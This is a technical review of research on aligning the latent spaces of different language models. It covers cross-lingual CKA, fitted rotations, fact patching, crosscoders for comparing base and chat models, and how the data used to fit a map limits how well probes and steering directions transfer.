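Unlike older word embeddings, language models compute a new vector for a word in every context. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models each trained on a single language can be aligned in the same way as word embeddings. They mostly used Goldfish models, which have the same architecture for every language and are trained on amounts of text adjusted to carry about the same information. Each model has its own vocabulary and corpus. In an audit of the text for the nine main languages, at most 0.1% of the lines in the non-English corpora were in English.

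Zhou and colleagues gave an English sentence to the English model and its French translation to the French model, and averaged over the words to get one vector from each model. They then calculated CKA over a collection of these matched sentences. As a control, they shuffled the sentences in one language so that each was paired with the translation of a different sentence.

Across all 36 pairs of the nine languages, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.78 for matched sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones when later words were given more weight. With equal weights for all words, the averages were 0.72 and 0.15. These equal-weight averages may be slightly too low, because the appendix lists every pair for that version and none has a matched-sentence value below 0.73. However, the gap between matched and shuffled sentences is almost the same in the appendix as in the reported averages.

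Zhou and colleagues say the gap isolates the correspondence in meaning. It probably also reflects sentence length, since long sentences usually have long translations, and names, numbers and punctuation, which often carry over. Shuffling disrupts all of these matches along with the match in meaning. Shuffling only among sentences of similar length would rule out length as an explanation.

Similarity increased with the amount of training text. The Goldfish family has versions trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 MB, and CKA for matched sentences rose at every step. The step from 10 to 100 MB also increases the model size from 39 million to 125 million parameters, but the other two steps keep the architecture constant, so the amount of text seems to matter by itself.

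A higher CKA with more text does not show that the gap due to language is shrinking. Two English models trained on different samples might become more alike at the same rate, which would leave that gap unchanged. Zhou and colleagues did not train such pairs of English models.

They also compared five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups, one each for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. CKA ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 across the ten pairs of models and averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences. Similarity between the languages seems to have mattered more than similarity between the architectures. The English and Portuguese models scored 0.84 despite having different architectures, while the English and Chinese models, which share one, scored 0.70.

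The Polish model had the lowest scores. It uses the architecture of Qwen2.5, a multilingual model. If it also started from Qwen2.5's weights, it is not truly monolingual. Leaving it out raises the average to 0.76, so the main result doesn't depend on it.

### Fitting a rotation between languages

CKA doesn't produce a map between latent spaces, so Zhou and colleagues also fitted maps between the Goldfish models on about 4,000 translated sentences. With a rotation, the correct translation was the nearest of roughly 1,000 new sentences 89% of the time. The figure was 81% with either a general linear map or a small non-linear network, and 0.2% without a map.

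Overfitting is a less likely reason for the rotation's advantage here than in Maiorca and colleagues' experiment, because Zhou and colleagues used about five times as many pairs as dimensions and tuned a ridge penalty. They attribute the advantage to the rotation preserving all angles, on which retrieval by cosine similarity depends. The linear map had a lower squared error, 0.44 versus the rotation's 0.69, because it can shrink directions that it predicts badly.

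Retrieval was again good despite a large error. In a middle layer, the error remaining after rotation was 0.79 to 0.93 times the size of the target vectors, depending on the language. These figures imply an R² of at most 0.38 for the best of the four pairs studied and at most 0.14 for the worst. In the same layer, the correct French, Chinese or Arabic sentence still ranked first 92 to 98% of the time.

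Part of this error comes from using a rotation. If the two models have nothing in common along some direction, the best prediction there is the average, and the error equals the variance. A rotation can't predict the average, because it has to put some of the source's variation there. If both sides vary equally, the expected error is then twice the variance. The low R² therefore exaggerates how much the models differ. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the error lay outside the 50 directions along which the target vectors varied most.

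### Moving a fact from an English model to a German one

In the most demanding test, Zhou and colleagues used the rotation to change what a model predicts. They ran the English model on "The capital of France is" and recorded its vectors at the word "France". They then ran the German model on a German version of the prompt that named a different country, and replaced its vectors at that country's name with the rotated English ones. They counted this as a success if it raised the German model's probability for Paris.

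With English as the source and five other languages as targets, 66 to 85% of patches succeeded. When the target model received its own vector for the other country, 76 to 98% succeeded. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English ones succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English vectors succeeded less often than that. The researchers had fitted the rotations on averages over whole sentences, yet the rotations also worked on single words in the middle of a prompt.

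The size of the effect depends on the first patched layer, which Zhou and colleagues chose separately for each target language to give the best results. With a fixed layer, the score for German and capitals was 80% instead of 85%. They used this fixed layer for seven kinds of fact. The table shows the four with at least 398 test cases, and gives the recovery with the random vector's score as the baseline.

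| Fact | German model's own vector | Rotated English vector | Random vector | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% | 64% |
| Country of a city | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% | 59% |
| City of a landmark | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% | 58% |
| Continent of a country | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% | 58% |

The rotated English vector did better than the German model's own vector on two of the three smaller sets, probably by chance, since each set had only 56 cases.

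The abstract says that the patch flips the German model's prediction to the English model's answer in most cases. The success rate doesn't show this, because a patch counts as a success if it makes the English model's answer more probable, even if another answer is still the most probable. A patch with any foreign country might also lower the probability of the original capital in the German model and so raise the probability of all the others, including Paris. The random vectors don't rule this out, since they don't represent a country. A better control would be to patch in Spain and check whether Paris still becomes more probable.

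Even with these reservations, the rotation transfers information that the German model can use. Sentence length and punctuation are unlikely to explain this result, so the experiment also makes the high CKA scores more convincing.

### Amount of data, competence and shared content

Vulić and colleagues found that small corpora make languages harder to align, and Zhou and colleagues found that CKA rises with the amount of text. In both cases, the amount of text might matter only because it affects how well a model learns its language.

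Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, argue for this view. They trained a small model on 92 million words of French for BabyLM, a competition for models trained on about as much language as a child encounters. They then fitted a rotation from its word embeddings to those of two English models. One was GPT-2, and the other had the same architecture as the French model. The second English model was trained on 6.5 billion tokens but failed to learn English grammar, scoring at chance on a grammar test.

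For GPT-2, 68.8% of held-out French words were closest to the correct English word, averaged over five training runs of the French model. The figure for the failed model was 25%. Wasserman and Beauchemin conclude that alignment follows grammatical competence rather than length of training.

The experiment is too small to support this. It used 194 word pairs to fit a rotation in 768 dimensions and 48 others to test it. With 48 words, a score of 25% has a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 39%, so chance in which words were tested would not explain the whole difference. But the scores may come from different tests. The paper gives the level of random guessing as 3.8%, or one in 26. The failed model's scores of 25.0, 52.1 and 66.7% for the nearest one, five and ten words correspond to 12, 25 and 32 out of 48. If the test for GPT-2 had only 26 candidates, it was the easier one.

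The paper's other measure, which is similar to R², also gives the opposite result. It was 0.51 for the failed model and 0.40 for GPT-2, so the rotation fitted the failed model's vectors more closely. This could happen if the failed model gives many words similar vectors, which are easy to approximate and hard to tell apart. Finally, there is only one failed model, and it differs from GPT-2 in its training text as well as its grammar. It still illustrates that a large amount of text does not guarantee a well-trained model.

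Some of Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that what models are trained on matters more than how well they learn it. Across the 36 pairs of Goldfish models, CKA had a rank correlation of −0.64 with the difference in syntax between the languages, and −0.43 with the models' average loss on the test sentences, a measure of how badly they had learned their languages. This isn't a fair comparison, however, because all the models were trained on comparable amounts of text and probably differed little in how well they had learned. The 36 pairs are also far from independent, because they come from only nine models.

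Zhou and colleagues also paired models trained on 1,000 MB of text with models trained on 100 MB. Pairs in the same language scored much higher than pairs in different languages, although the difference in corpus size was the same. One possible reason is shared content, because the same-language models were tested on identical sentences instead of translations, and the smaller corpus may overlap with the larger one.

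Training newspaper and medical models with two seeds each, on 100 MB and 1,000 MB of text, would better separate these explanations. If the gap to the same-data baseline closes with more text, the amount of data explains it. If the gap remains, the difference in content has a lasting effect.

To test the effect of competence separately from that of content, the researchers could save checkpoints of each model during training and compare those with the same loss on a neutral text, such as an encyclopedia. If models with equal loss align equally well whatever they were trained on, competence alone would explain the results.

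### Models that differ only in fine-tuning

Most chat models start as base models trained to predict text and are then fine-tuned on conversations. Fine-tuning continues from the base model's weights, so the chat model begins with the same neurons in the same order as the base model. Fine-tuning changes the weights gradually, and nothing in the process favors rotating the whole space.

The natural baseline is therefore the identity map, ŷ = x, which uses the base model's vector unchanged as the prediction for the chat model. This map was useless between Zhou and colleagues' separately trained models, but between a base model and its chat version, its error is the change that fine-tuning made to the vector. A fitted map is informative only to the extent that it improves on this baseline.

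A fitted map can also hide what fine-tuning did. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every representation, a linear map with a shift would absorb the change and score a perfect R², while the identity map would reveal it. When a fitted map is needed, ridge regression can be adapted by penalising the distance from the identity, α‖W − I‖², instead of the size of the weights. The solution is

W = (M + αI)(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹

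This method is close to least squares where the data used to fit the map vary a lot, but it leaves the vector almost unchanged where they hardly vary. Leaving the vector unchanged is a sensible guess for two models with a common origin.

Applying a base model's sparse autoencoder directly to the chat model tests whether the identity map works between their latent spaces. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that the autoencoders reconstructed the chat models' vectors well for most, but not all, of the models they tried. Between McCann's copies of Pythia-70m, which had different seeds, an autoencoder transferred only after a rotation. Sharing the starting weights evidently keeps the coordinates mostly intact, even when the fine-tuning data are very different from the original text.

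Good reconstruction does not show that fine-tuning added nothing, because a new feature that is rarely active contributes little to the average error. Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), look for such features. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature has one strength fᵢ for a given input, but separate directions uᵢ in the base model and vᵢ in the chat model. With a for the base model's vector and c for the chat model's, training minimises

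‖a − Σ fᵢuᵢ‖² + ‖c − Σ fᵢvᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

The last term keeps the number of active features small. A feature belongs to both models if uᵢ and vᵢ have similar lengths, and seems to be new in the chat model if uᵢ has shrunk to zero. In early results, most features were shared and a small group appeared to exist in only one model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of these apparently new features are artefacts of the last term. One artefact is shrinkage. Suppose a feature with strength 1 has a true length of 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. The length s that minimises (t − s)² + λs for a true length t is t − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, the crosscoder gives the feature a length of 0.75 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so the feature looks new even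 though the base model had a weak version of it.

The other artefact is splitting, where a crosscoder can represent one shared concept as two features, one with a direction only in the base model and one with a direction only in the chat model. If both are active on the same inputs, the penalty is ‖u‖ + ‖v‖, the same as for a single shared feature, so training does not favour the correct, shared representation.

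Minder and colleagues found both problems in a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They then trained another crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active and does not penalise their length. Weak directions therefore no longer shrink to zero, and splitting a concept uses two of the limited active features instead of one. This greatly reduced the artefacts. The remaining chat-only features were easier to interpret and included one for false information, one for personal questions and several related to refusals.

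These features plausibly come from the conversations used for fine-tuning, but comparing a base model with one chat model can't show which part of the data produced them. The comparison also has no same-data baseline. Fine-tuning the base model again on the same conversations in a different order might produce a somewhat different set of features. Fine-tuning one base model twice on each of two datasets would provide that baseline. All four models would start with the same coordinates, so the identity map could serve as the reference for every pair.

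## How the data used to fit the map limit where it works

The identity map between a base model and its chat version needs no fitting data, but a fitted map depends on the inputs the researcher ran through both models as well as on the models themselves. A fitted map can therefore fail badly on new inputs, even if the two latent spaces correspond on those inputs.

### Maps that failed between misconceptions and arithmetic

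In their March 2026 experiment, Armstrong and colleagues used ridge regression to fit each map on only 200 questions, either TruthfulQA's misconceptions or GSM8K's arithmetic problems. On 100 new questions from the same domain, the mean R² was 0.34 for TruthfulQA and 0.26 for GSM8K. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had a mean R² of −3.83 on GSM8K, and maps fitted on GSM8K scored −1.73 on TruthfulQA. All 20 pairs of models had negative scores in both directions, and the worst was −8.17. For one pair, the researchers also tried 16 combinations of layers, and the maps failed in all of them.

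Besides inferring that the two kinds of reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces, they took the strongly negative scores as a sign of active interference.

There is a simpler possible cause. Suppose that a map fitted on TruthfulQA had learned nothing about arithmetic and returned the average TruthfulQA vector for every GSM8K problem. Its score would be

R² = −‖ȳ_G − ȳ_T‖² / V

where ȳ_G and ȳ_T are the target model's average vectors for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and V is the mean squared distance of the GSM8K vectors from ȳ_G. This gives −3.83 if the two averages are about twice as far apart as a typical GSM8K vector is from ȳ_G. That is plausible, because arithmetic word problems are much alike and their vectors probably lie close together. The map wouldn't need to interfere with anything to score this badly.

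Orthogonal subspaces would not show that the models differ, either. Suppose that the representations of misconceptions and arithmetic problems vary along perpendicular directions in both models, and that a single linear map translates all of these directions correctly. A researcher who fits a map using only misconceptions cannot learn how to translate the arithmetic directions, because her inputs never vary along them. Her map will fail on arithmetic even though one linear map would work for both kinds of input.

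### One map for nine domains

In a later paper, Armstrong and colleagues tested nine domains, including law, programming and reading comprehension in Spanish, and reproduced the original failure almost exactly. They used 600 fitting questions instead of 200 and a different set of model pairs, and maps fitted on TruthfulQA had a mean R² of −3.82 on GSM8K. The average score was negative for 90% of the 72 pairings of a fitting domain with a different test domain.

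The table shows the mean R² in the middle layers, averaged over all 110 ordered pairs of models.

| Questions used to fit the map | Number | Tested on | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain | 600 | The same domain | 0.48 |
| One domain | 600 | The other eight | −1.94 |
| All nine domains | 5,400 | All nine | 0.47 |
| All nine domains | 600 | All nine | 0.27 |
| Eight domains | 4,800 | The ninth | −0.62 |
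| All nine domains, with the pairs shuffled | 600 | All nine | −1.44 |

The nine-domain map scored at most 0.12 below a separate map, with the largest gap on programming. It was fitted on nine times as many questions as each separate map, but the extra data cannot explain why its score was positive, because a map fitted on only 600 questions, about 67 from each domain, scored 0.27 (fourth row). The extra questions raised the score to 0.47.

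The shuffled map can do little more than return the overall average with some noise, and it scored −1.44. In the March experiments, shuffling within one domain did much less harm (−0.27 and −0.22). The difference suggests that missing each domain's average vector is enough to make a map much worse. This may also explain much of the −1.94 for single-domain maps.

If the correspondence between two models changed from one region of the latent space to another, maps fitted on small regions should be more accurate than one global map. Armstrong and colleagues tested this on 20 pairs by fitting a separate map for each test question on its nearest neighbours among the fitting questions. These local maps were less accurate than the global map when fitted on 25 to 400 neighbours, and matched it or did very slightly better with 800 to 1,600. The test somewhat favours the global map because small local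 maps have less data to learn from, but the results show no sign of the sharp boundaries between domains that the March paper proposed.

The March paper recommends fitting a map on data that represent the domain where it will be used. This advice still holds, and the score of −0.62 on the ninth domain supports it.

### A score for coverage

A researcher who wants to transfer a probe or steering direction to another model needs to know whether the data used to fit the map vary along that direction. Armstrong and colleagues derive a score for this from the ridge regression formula.

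Assume that the two models correspond linearly, so that y = Ax + b plus noise unrelated to x. Here A is the true map, which the researcher is trying to find. Centring the vectors removes b. The matrix M = YᵀX then equals AXᵀX on average, and the ridge solution M(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ becomes

W = AS, with S = XᵀX(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹

The fitted map therefore shrinks the input and then applies the true map. The shrinking step, S, multiplies the input's component along each eigenvector of XᵀX by the usual ridge factor λ/(λ + α), which is close to 1 in directions where the fitting inputs vary a lot and 0 in directions where they never vary.

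Many tools are the difference between two average vectors, for example those of correct and incorrect answers. If this difference is d in the source model, it is Ad in the target model, apart from noise. The map instead produces Wd = ASd. The two agree if S leaves d unchanged, so the coverage score is the share of d's length that remains after the shrinking step:

c = ‖Sd‖ / ‖d‖

Suppose XᵀX is diagonal with entries 99 and 0.1, the penalty α is 1, and the tool is d = (0.6, 0.8). S multiplies the first coordinate by 99/100 = 0.99 and the second by 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09, so Sd ≈ (0.594, 0.073). Since d has length 1, c is the length of Sd, about 0.60. If A is the identity, the carried direction points 46° away from the correct one. The two models are identical in this case, so all of that error comes from the fitting data.

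Each diagonal entry is the sum of the inputs' squared positions along one axis, so adding about nine inputs, each one unit from the average along the second axis, would raise the second entry from 0.1 to about 9. The second factor would then be 9/10 = 0.9, Sd would be (0.594, 0.72), and c would rise to about 0.93. The carried direction would be less than 3° from the correct one. So a few well-chosen inputs can improve a particular tool more than thousands of inputs that vary along other directions.

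For a general A, Armstrong and colleagues prove that the expected carried tool and the expected native tool differ by an angle θ with

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖d‖ / ‖Ad‖

and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. If A is a rotation, κ is 1. It is larger if the target model represents the tool's direction more weakly than others. The bound is cautious. With κ = 1, it allows up to 53° in the first case and 21° in the second, far more than the actual error in the second case. With κ = 3, it sets no limit on the angle even when c is 0.93.

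Computing c requires only the source model's vectors for the map-fitting inputs and for the inputs that define the tool. The target model affects c only because researchers use its vectors to choose α. The score therefore takes little compute, but it contains almost no information about whether the two models correspond, and the proof assumes that they do.

The number of inputs used to fit the map also limits where it works, because n centred vectors can vary along at most n − 1 independent directions. The 200 questions in the March experiment therefore covered at most 199 independent directions in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

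### Carrying tools between 11 models

Armstrong and colleagues then transferred tools between the same 11 models, which come from five families and have between 1 and 72 billion parameters. One tool, the correctness direction, is the average difference between the source model's vectors for correct and incorrect answers to 50 multiple-choice questions. To answer a question, they chose the option whose vector lay furthest along this direction. They built such directions for TruthfulQA and for ARC, a set of school science questions. They also transferred a probe, built from 100 labelled film reviews, that distinguishes favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

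The maps being compared were fitted on different data. The broadest set combined data from the nine domains with task prompts, which were either possible answers to 200 questions from each of the two question sets or 256 film reviews. The prompts had no labels showing which answers were correct or which reviews were favourable.

| Map-fitting data | ARC coverage | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA coverage | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment coverage | Sentiment accuracy |
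|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K only | 0.31 | −65% | 0.32 | 15% | 0.30 | 57.5% |
| Nine domains | 0.58 | 16% | 0.64 | 77% | 0.63 | 81.7% |
| Nine domains and similar prompts from other datasets | 0.77 | 73% | 0.73 | 82% | 0.87 | 88.6% |
| Nine domains and task prompts | 0.83 | 88% | 0.93 | 98% | 0.90 | 89.6% |

When the maps were fitted on the task prompts, the transferred sentiment probe was as accurate as the target models' own probes, which averaged 89.5%. Directions that control refusals in chat models also transferred much better when the fitting data covered the relevant kind of prompt.

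The nine-domain map had low recovery on ARC even though its fitting data included 600 ARC questions. Those questions came without answers, while the correctness direction uses vectors for a question followed by a possible answer. Coverage therefore depends on the form of the text as well as its subject. Including answers to questions from other datasets in the fitting data raised recovery on ARC from 16% to 73%.

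ARC and TruthfulQA also have different recoveries at similar levels of coverage, partly because of how the paper measures recovery. A recovery of zero means doing as well as the target model does by choosing the most probable answer. That baseline is demanding on ARC, where a random source direction carried through the nine-domain map scored −149%, compared with −3% on TruthfulQA. If the random direction is the zero point instead, the nine-domain map recovers about 66% on ARC and 78% on TruthfulQA, estimated from averages over model pairs. These figures fit the coverage scores of 0.58 and 0.64 much better.

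The task prompts might reveal the tool in the target model without any help from the source. To check this, Armstrong and colleagues used a different tool, the direction along which the target's vectors for the same unlabelled prompts varied most. It recovered −14% of the gain on ARC and 86% on TruthfulQA, and for sentiment it was 22 percentage points less accurate than the target's own probe. The map therefore supplied essential information for ARC and sentiment, but TruthfulQA is a weaker test because most of the gain was available without the map.

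Across all maps, model pairs and random seeds, the rank correlation between coverage and performance was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between good and bad fitting data. Among model pairs with the same fitting data, coverage hardly predicted which pairs would do better on TruthfulQA or sentiment. The derivation implies this, since c contains little information about the target model. The score is useful for deciding whether a map needs more data, but not for ranking models by similarity.

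The paper also includes four base models. Between two different base models, the nine-domain map recovered only 48% of the sentiment probe's accuracy above chance. Adding reviews to the fitting data raised this to 97%. A researcher who had used only the first map could have concluded that base models represent sentiment differently.

### Other maps outside their fitting data

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) seem to disagree with this account. They fitted linear maps between text-embedding models on generic text from Wikipedia and film reviews. They then tested the translated embeddings on unrelated classification tasks, using classifiers trained on the target model's own embeddings. In some runs, they added 64 or 128 unlabelled examples from the task to the data used to fit the maps. The table gives averages over the three model pairs they tested.

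| Task | Generic text only | With 64 task examples | With 128 task examples | Target's own embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 79% | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| DBpedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia entry) | 67% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| TREC (6 kinds of question) | 61% | 80% | 84% | 96% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 56% | 62% | 62% | 68% |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task, because a map fitted on unrelated text recovers most of the accuracy. The AG News results support this best, although the accuracy there is 79 to 87% in the paper's text and 71.4 to 85.9% in its table. The other tasks support it less. On DBpedia, the map fitted on unrelated text lost 20 to 46 percentage points, depending on the models, and 64 examples were enough to recover most of the loss.

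Both parts of the result are consistent with the coverage explanation. A true map that works for every task may well exist, but fitting on generic text recovers only part of it. The loss on DBpedia is still odd, because DBpedia takes its entries from Wikipedia, which also supplied some of the generic text. As with the ARC questions, sharing a subject with the generic text was apparently not enough to prevent a loss.

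Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) used much less fitting data in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*. They compared five small language models from different organisations, one of which is not a transformer, using 200 short texts they wrote themselves. For the main test they used 160 of these, fitting each map on 128 and testing it on the other 32. In the last layer, a least-squares map found the right text 82–85% of the time. Rotating all the models into one shared space raised this to 91–93%. With only 128 examples in about 2,000 dimensions, least squares probably overfitted, so the advantage of rotations is weak evidence of how the models are related.

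Gabriel and colleagues then tested the shared space on kinds of text it had not been fitted on. Accuracy was still 90% for commands and plain lists, in groups of ten where guessing would give 10%, but only 30% for mathematical expressions. In a follow-up, it was 81% for ordinary prose full of numbers and 24% for notation dense with symbols, so the symbols seem to be more of a problem than the numbers. These figures are rough because each group had only ten texts.

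The map also did badly at first on code and foreign-language text. When Gabriel and colleagues added such text to the fitting data, accuracy on new examples of it rose from 45% to 84%, while accuracy on the original kinds of text fell only from 92% to 90%. Most of the failure therefore came from leaving such text out of the fitting data. They did not run the same test on mathematical notation, so its low score could come from the fitting data or from something else.

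The vec2vec method also works less well on data unlike the data it was fitted on, even though it uses a million embeddings from each model. Jha and colleagues fitted it on search queries and Wikipedia passages, then tested it on tweets and hospital records. The table gives top-1 accuracy for three of the model pairs, with the average cosine similarity between translated and true embeddings in brackets.

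| Models | Queries and Wikipedia | Tweets | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to E5 | 84% (0.83) | 53% (0.80) | 1% (0.82) |
| Granite to GTE | 95% (0.87) | 95% (0.85) | 8% (0.85) |
| GTE to Stella | 100% (0.89) | 100% (0.86) | 100% (0.85) |

On hospital records, accuracy fell sharply for the first two pairs while cosine similarity hardly changed. Hospital records have a lot in common, so their embeddings probably point in similar directions. A translated embedding that captures only what the records share can then have a high cosine similarity with the right record's embedding and be even closer to many wrong ones.

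The collapse may have occurred because the map never learned the directions that separate one record from another, or because its errors stayed the same size but caused more mismatches when the candidates were closer together. The records can be told apart, since matching between GTE and Stella was perfect, but those two models are so alike that their embeddings match even without translation. Measuring how much of the failure was due to the fitting data would require a map fitted partly on hospital records.

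### Broad fitting data and random directions

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, a linear map with a shift relates their representations. They limit this claim to inputs with the same coverage as the training data. To match that coverage, they fitted their maps on ten million tokens from either the Pile, a broad collection of text, or a mixture of the Pile and chat conversations.

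They then steered Gemma-2-9B with directions found in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, and compared the effect with that of directions found in Gemma-2-9B itself. On 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as openness and narcissism, the average correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the same large model answers the same questions in both cases and strongly prefers some answers with or without steering. Steering it weakly in two unrelated directions would leave most of those preferences intact and so also produce a high correlation. Bello and colleagues also add the map's shift to each translated direction, although the shift cancels out when one vector is subtracted from another. This could have made those directions less accurate. Finally, they did not compare their broad maps with narrow ones in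 this test, so it does not show how much broad data helped.

Random directions are a useful control for all such experiments. Armstrong and colleagues report that Syed (2026) used ridge regression to transfer a direction linked to misaligned behaviour across four model families. The transferred direction changed the target models' behaviour, but random directions and directions perpendicular to the transferred one changed it about as much. The map may have missed the right direction, or the direction may have no counterpart in the other families. The models may also have reacted to almost any perturbation of that size. Refitting the map could help only with the first problem.

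Armstrong and colleagues' own controls gave clearer results. Random directions classified film reviews with about chance accuracy (52%, or 47.5% when carried through the map). But their tools for correctness and sentiment only read the target's representations, so these results do not show that adding the carried directions would change the target's behavior.

### Separating a poor map from a real difference

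These results suggest a way to test why a map fails in some domain. A researcher can add inputs from that domain to the data used to fit the map, refit it, and test it on held-out inputs from the same domain. If the failure disappears, the fitting data caused it. Only the error that remains after refitting is evidence that the models differ.

The toy newspaper and medical models show both parts. The map fitted on health-policy articles, where the political and clinical features always coincided, had an R² of −1.5 on texts where the two features were independent. Refitting the map by least squares on texts of the second kind raises R² to 0.5, because the map no longer uses the political feature to predict the clinical one. This improvement of 2.0 is due to the fitting data. The remaining 0.5 between this R² and a perfect score of 1 reflects a real difference between the models, since the newspaper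 model has no clinical feature.

With real models, even a perfect set of fitting inputs would not bring R² to 1. The remaining gap therefore has to be compared with the same-data baseline, with the maps for both pairs of models fitted on the same data. The new inputs should also be added to the old ones, because a map fitted only on the new inputs may lose accuracy where it used to work.

It also helps to check that the target model passes the test with its own representations. Gorbett and Jana, for example, fitted maps between middle layers of Llama and Qwen models and sent the translated vectors directly to the target's output head, skipping its remaining layers. Accuracy was 0%, and they concluded that linear compatibility appears only in the last one or two layers. But the output head is trained on vectors from the last layer, so the target's own middle-layer vectors might have failed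 too. Armstrong and colleagues' maps between middle layers had an average R² of 0.47, which suggests a good deal of linear correspondence there.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the map altogether. Asperti and Tonelli searched StyleGAN's latent space directly for unusual faces, but the search failed. Because they did not use the map in this search, the data used to fit it cannot be the reason for the failure.

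If a map still fails after refitting, the true relation between the models may not be linear, the researcher may have compared layers with different functions, or the new inputs may be too few. On ARC, adding the possible answers to ten questions from each set gave an average recovery between 14% and 65%, depending on which questions were drawn. Even with the answers to 200 questions from each set, coverage on ARC was only 0.83.

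In those ARC results, the two smallest source models recovered between −25% and 89%, depending on the target, while every larger source recovered at least 86%. The small models' own correctness directions also did little better than choosing the most probable answer, so these models may lack what the tool needs. But the larger sources also had better coverage, so the fitting data may explain part of the difference.

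Good test results after refitting can also be misleading. If the same texts are both political and clinical in the new fitting inputs and in the held-out inputs, the map can again use one feature in place of the other without the test detecting it. Taking the held-out inputs from a different source makes an undetected substitution less likely, because an accidental link in one collection may be absent from another.
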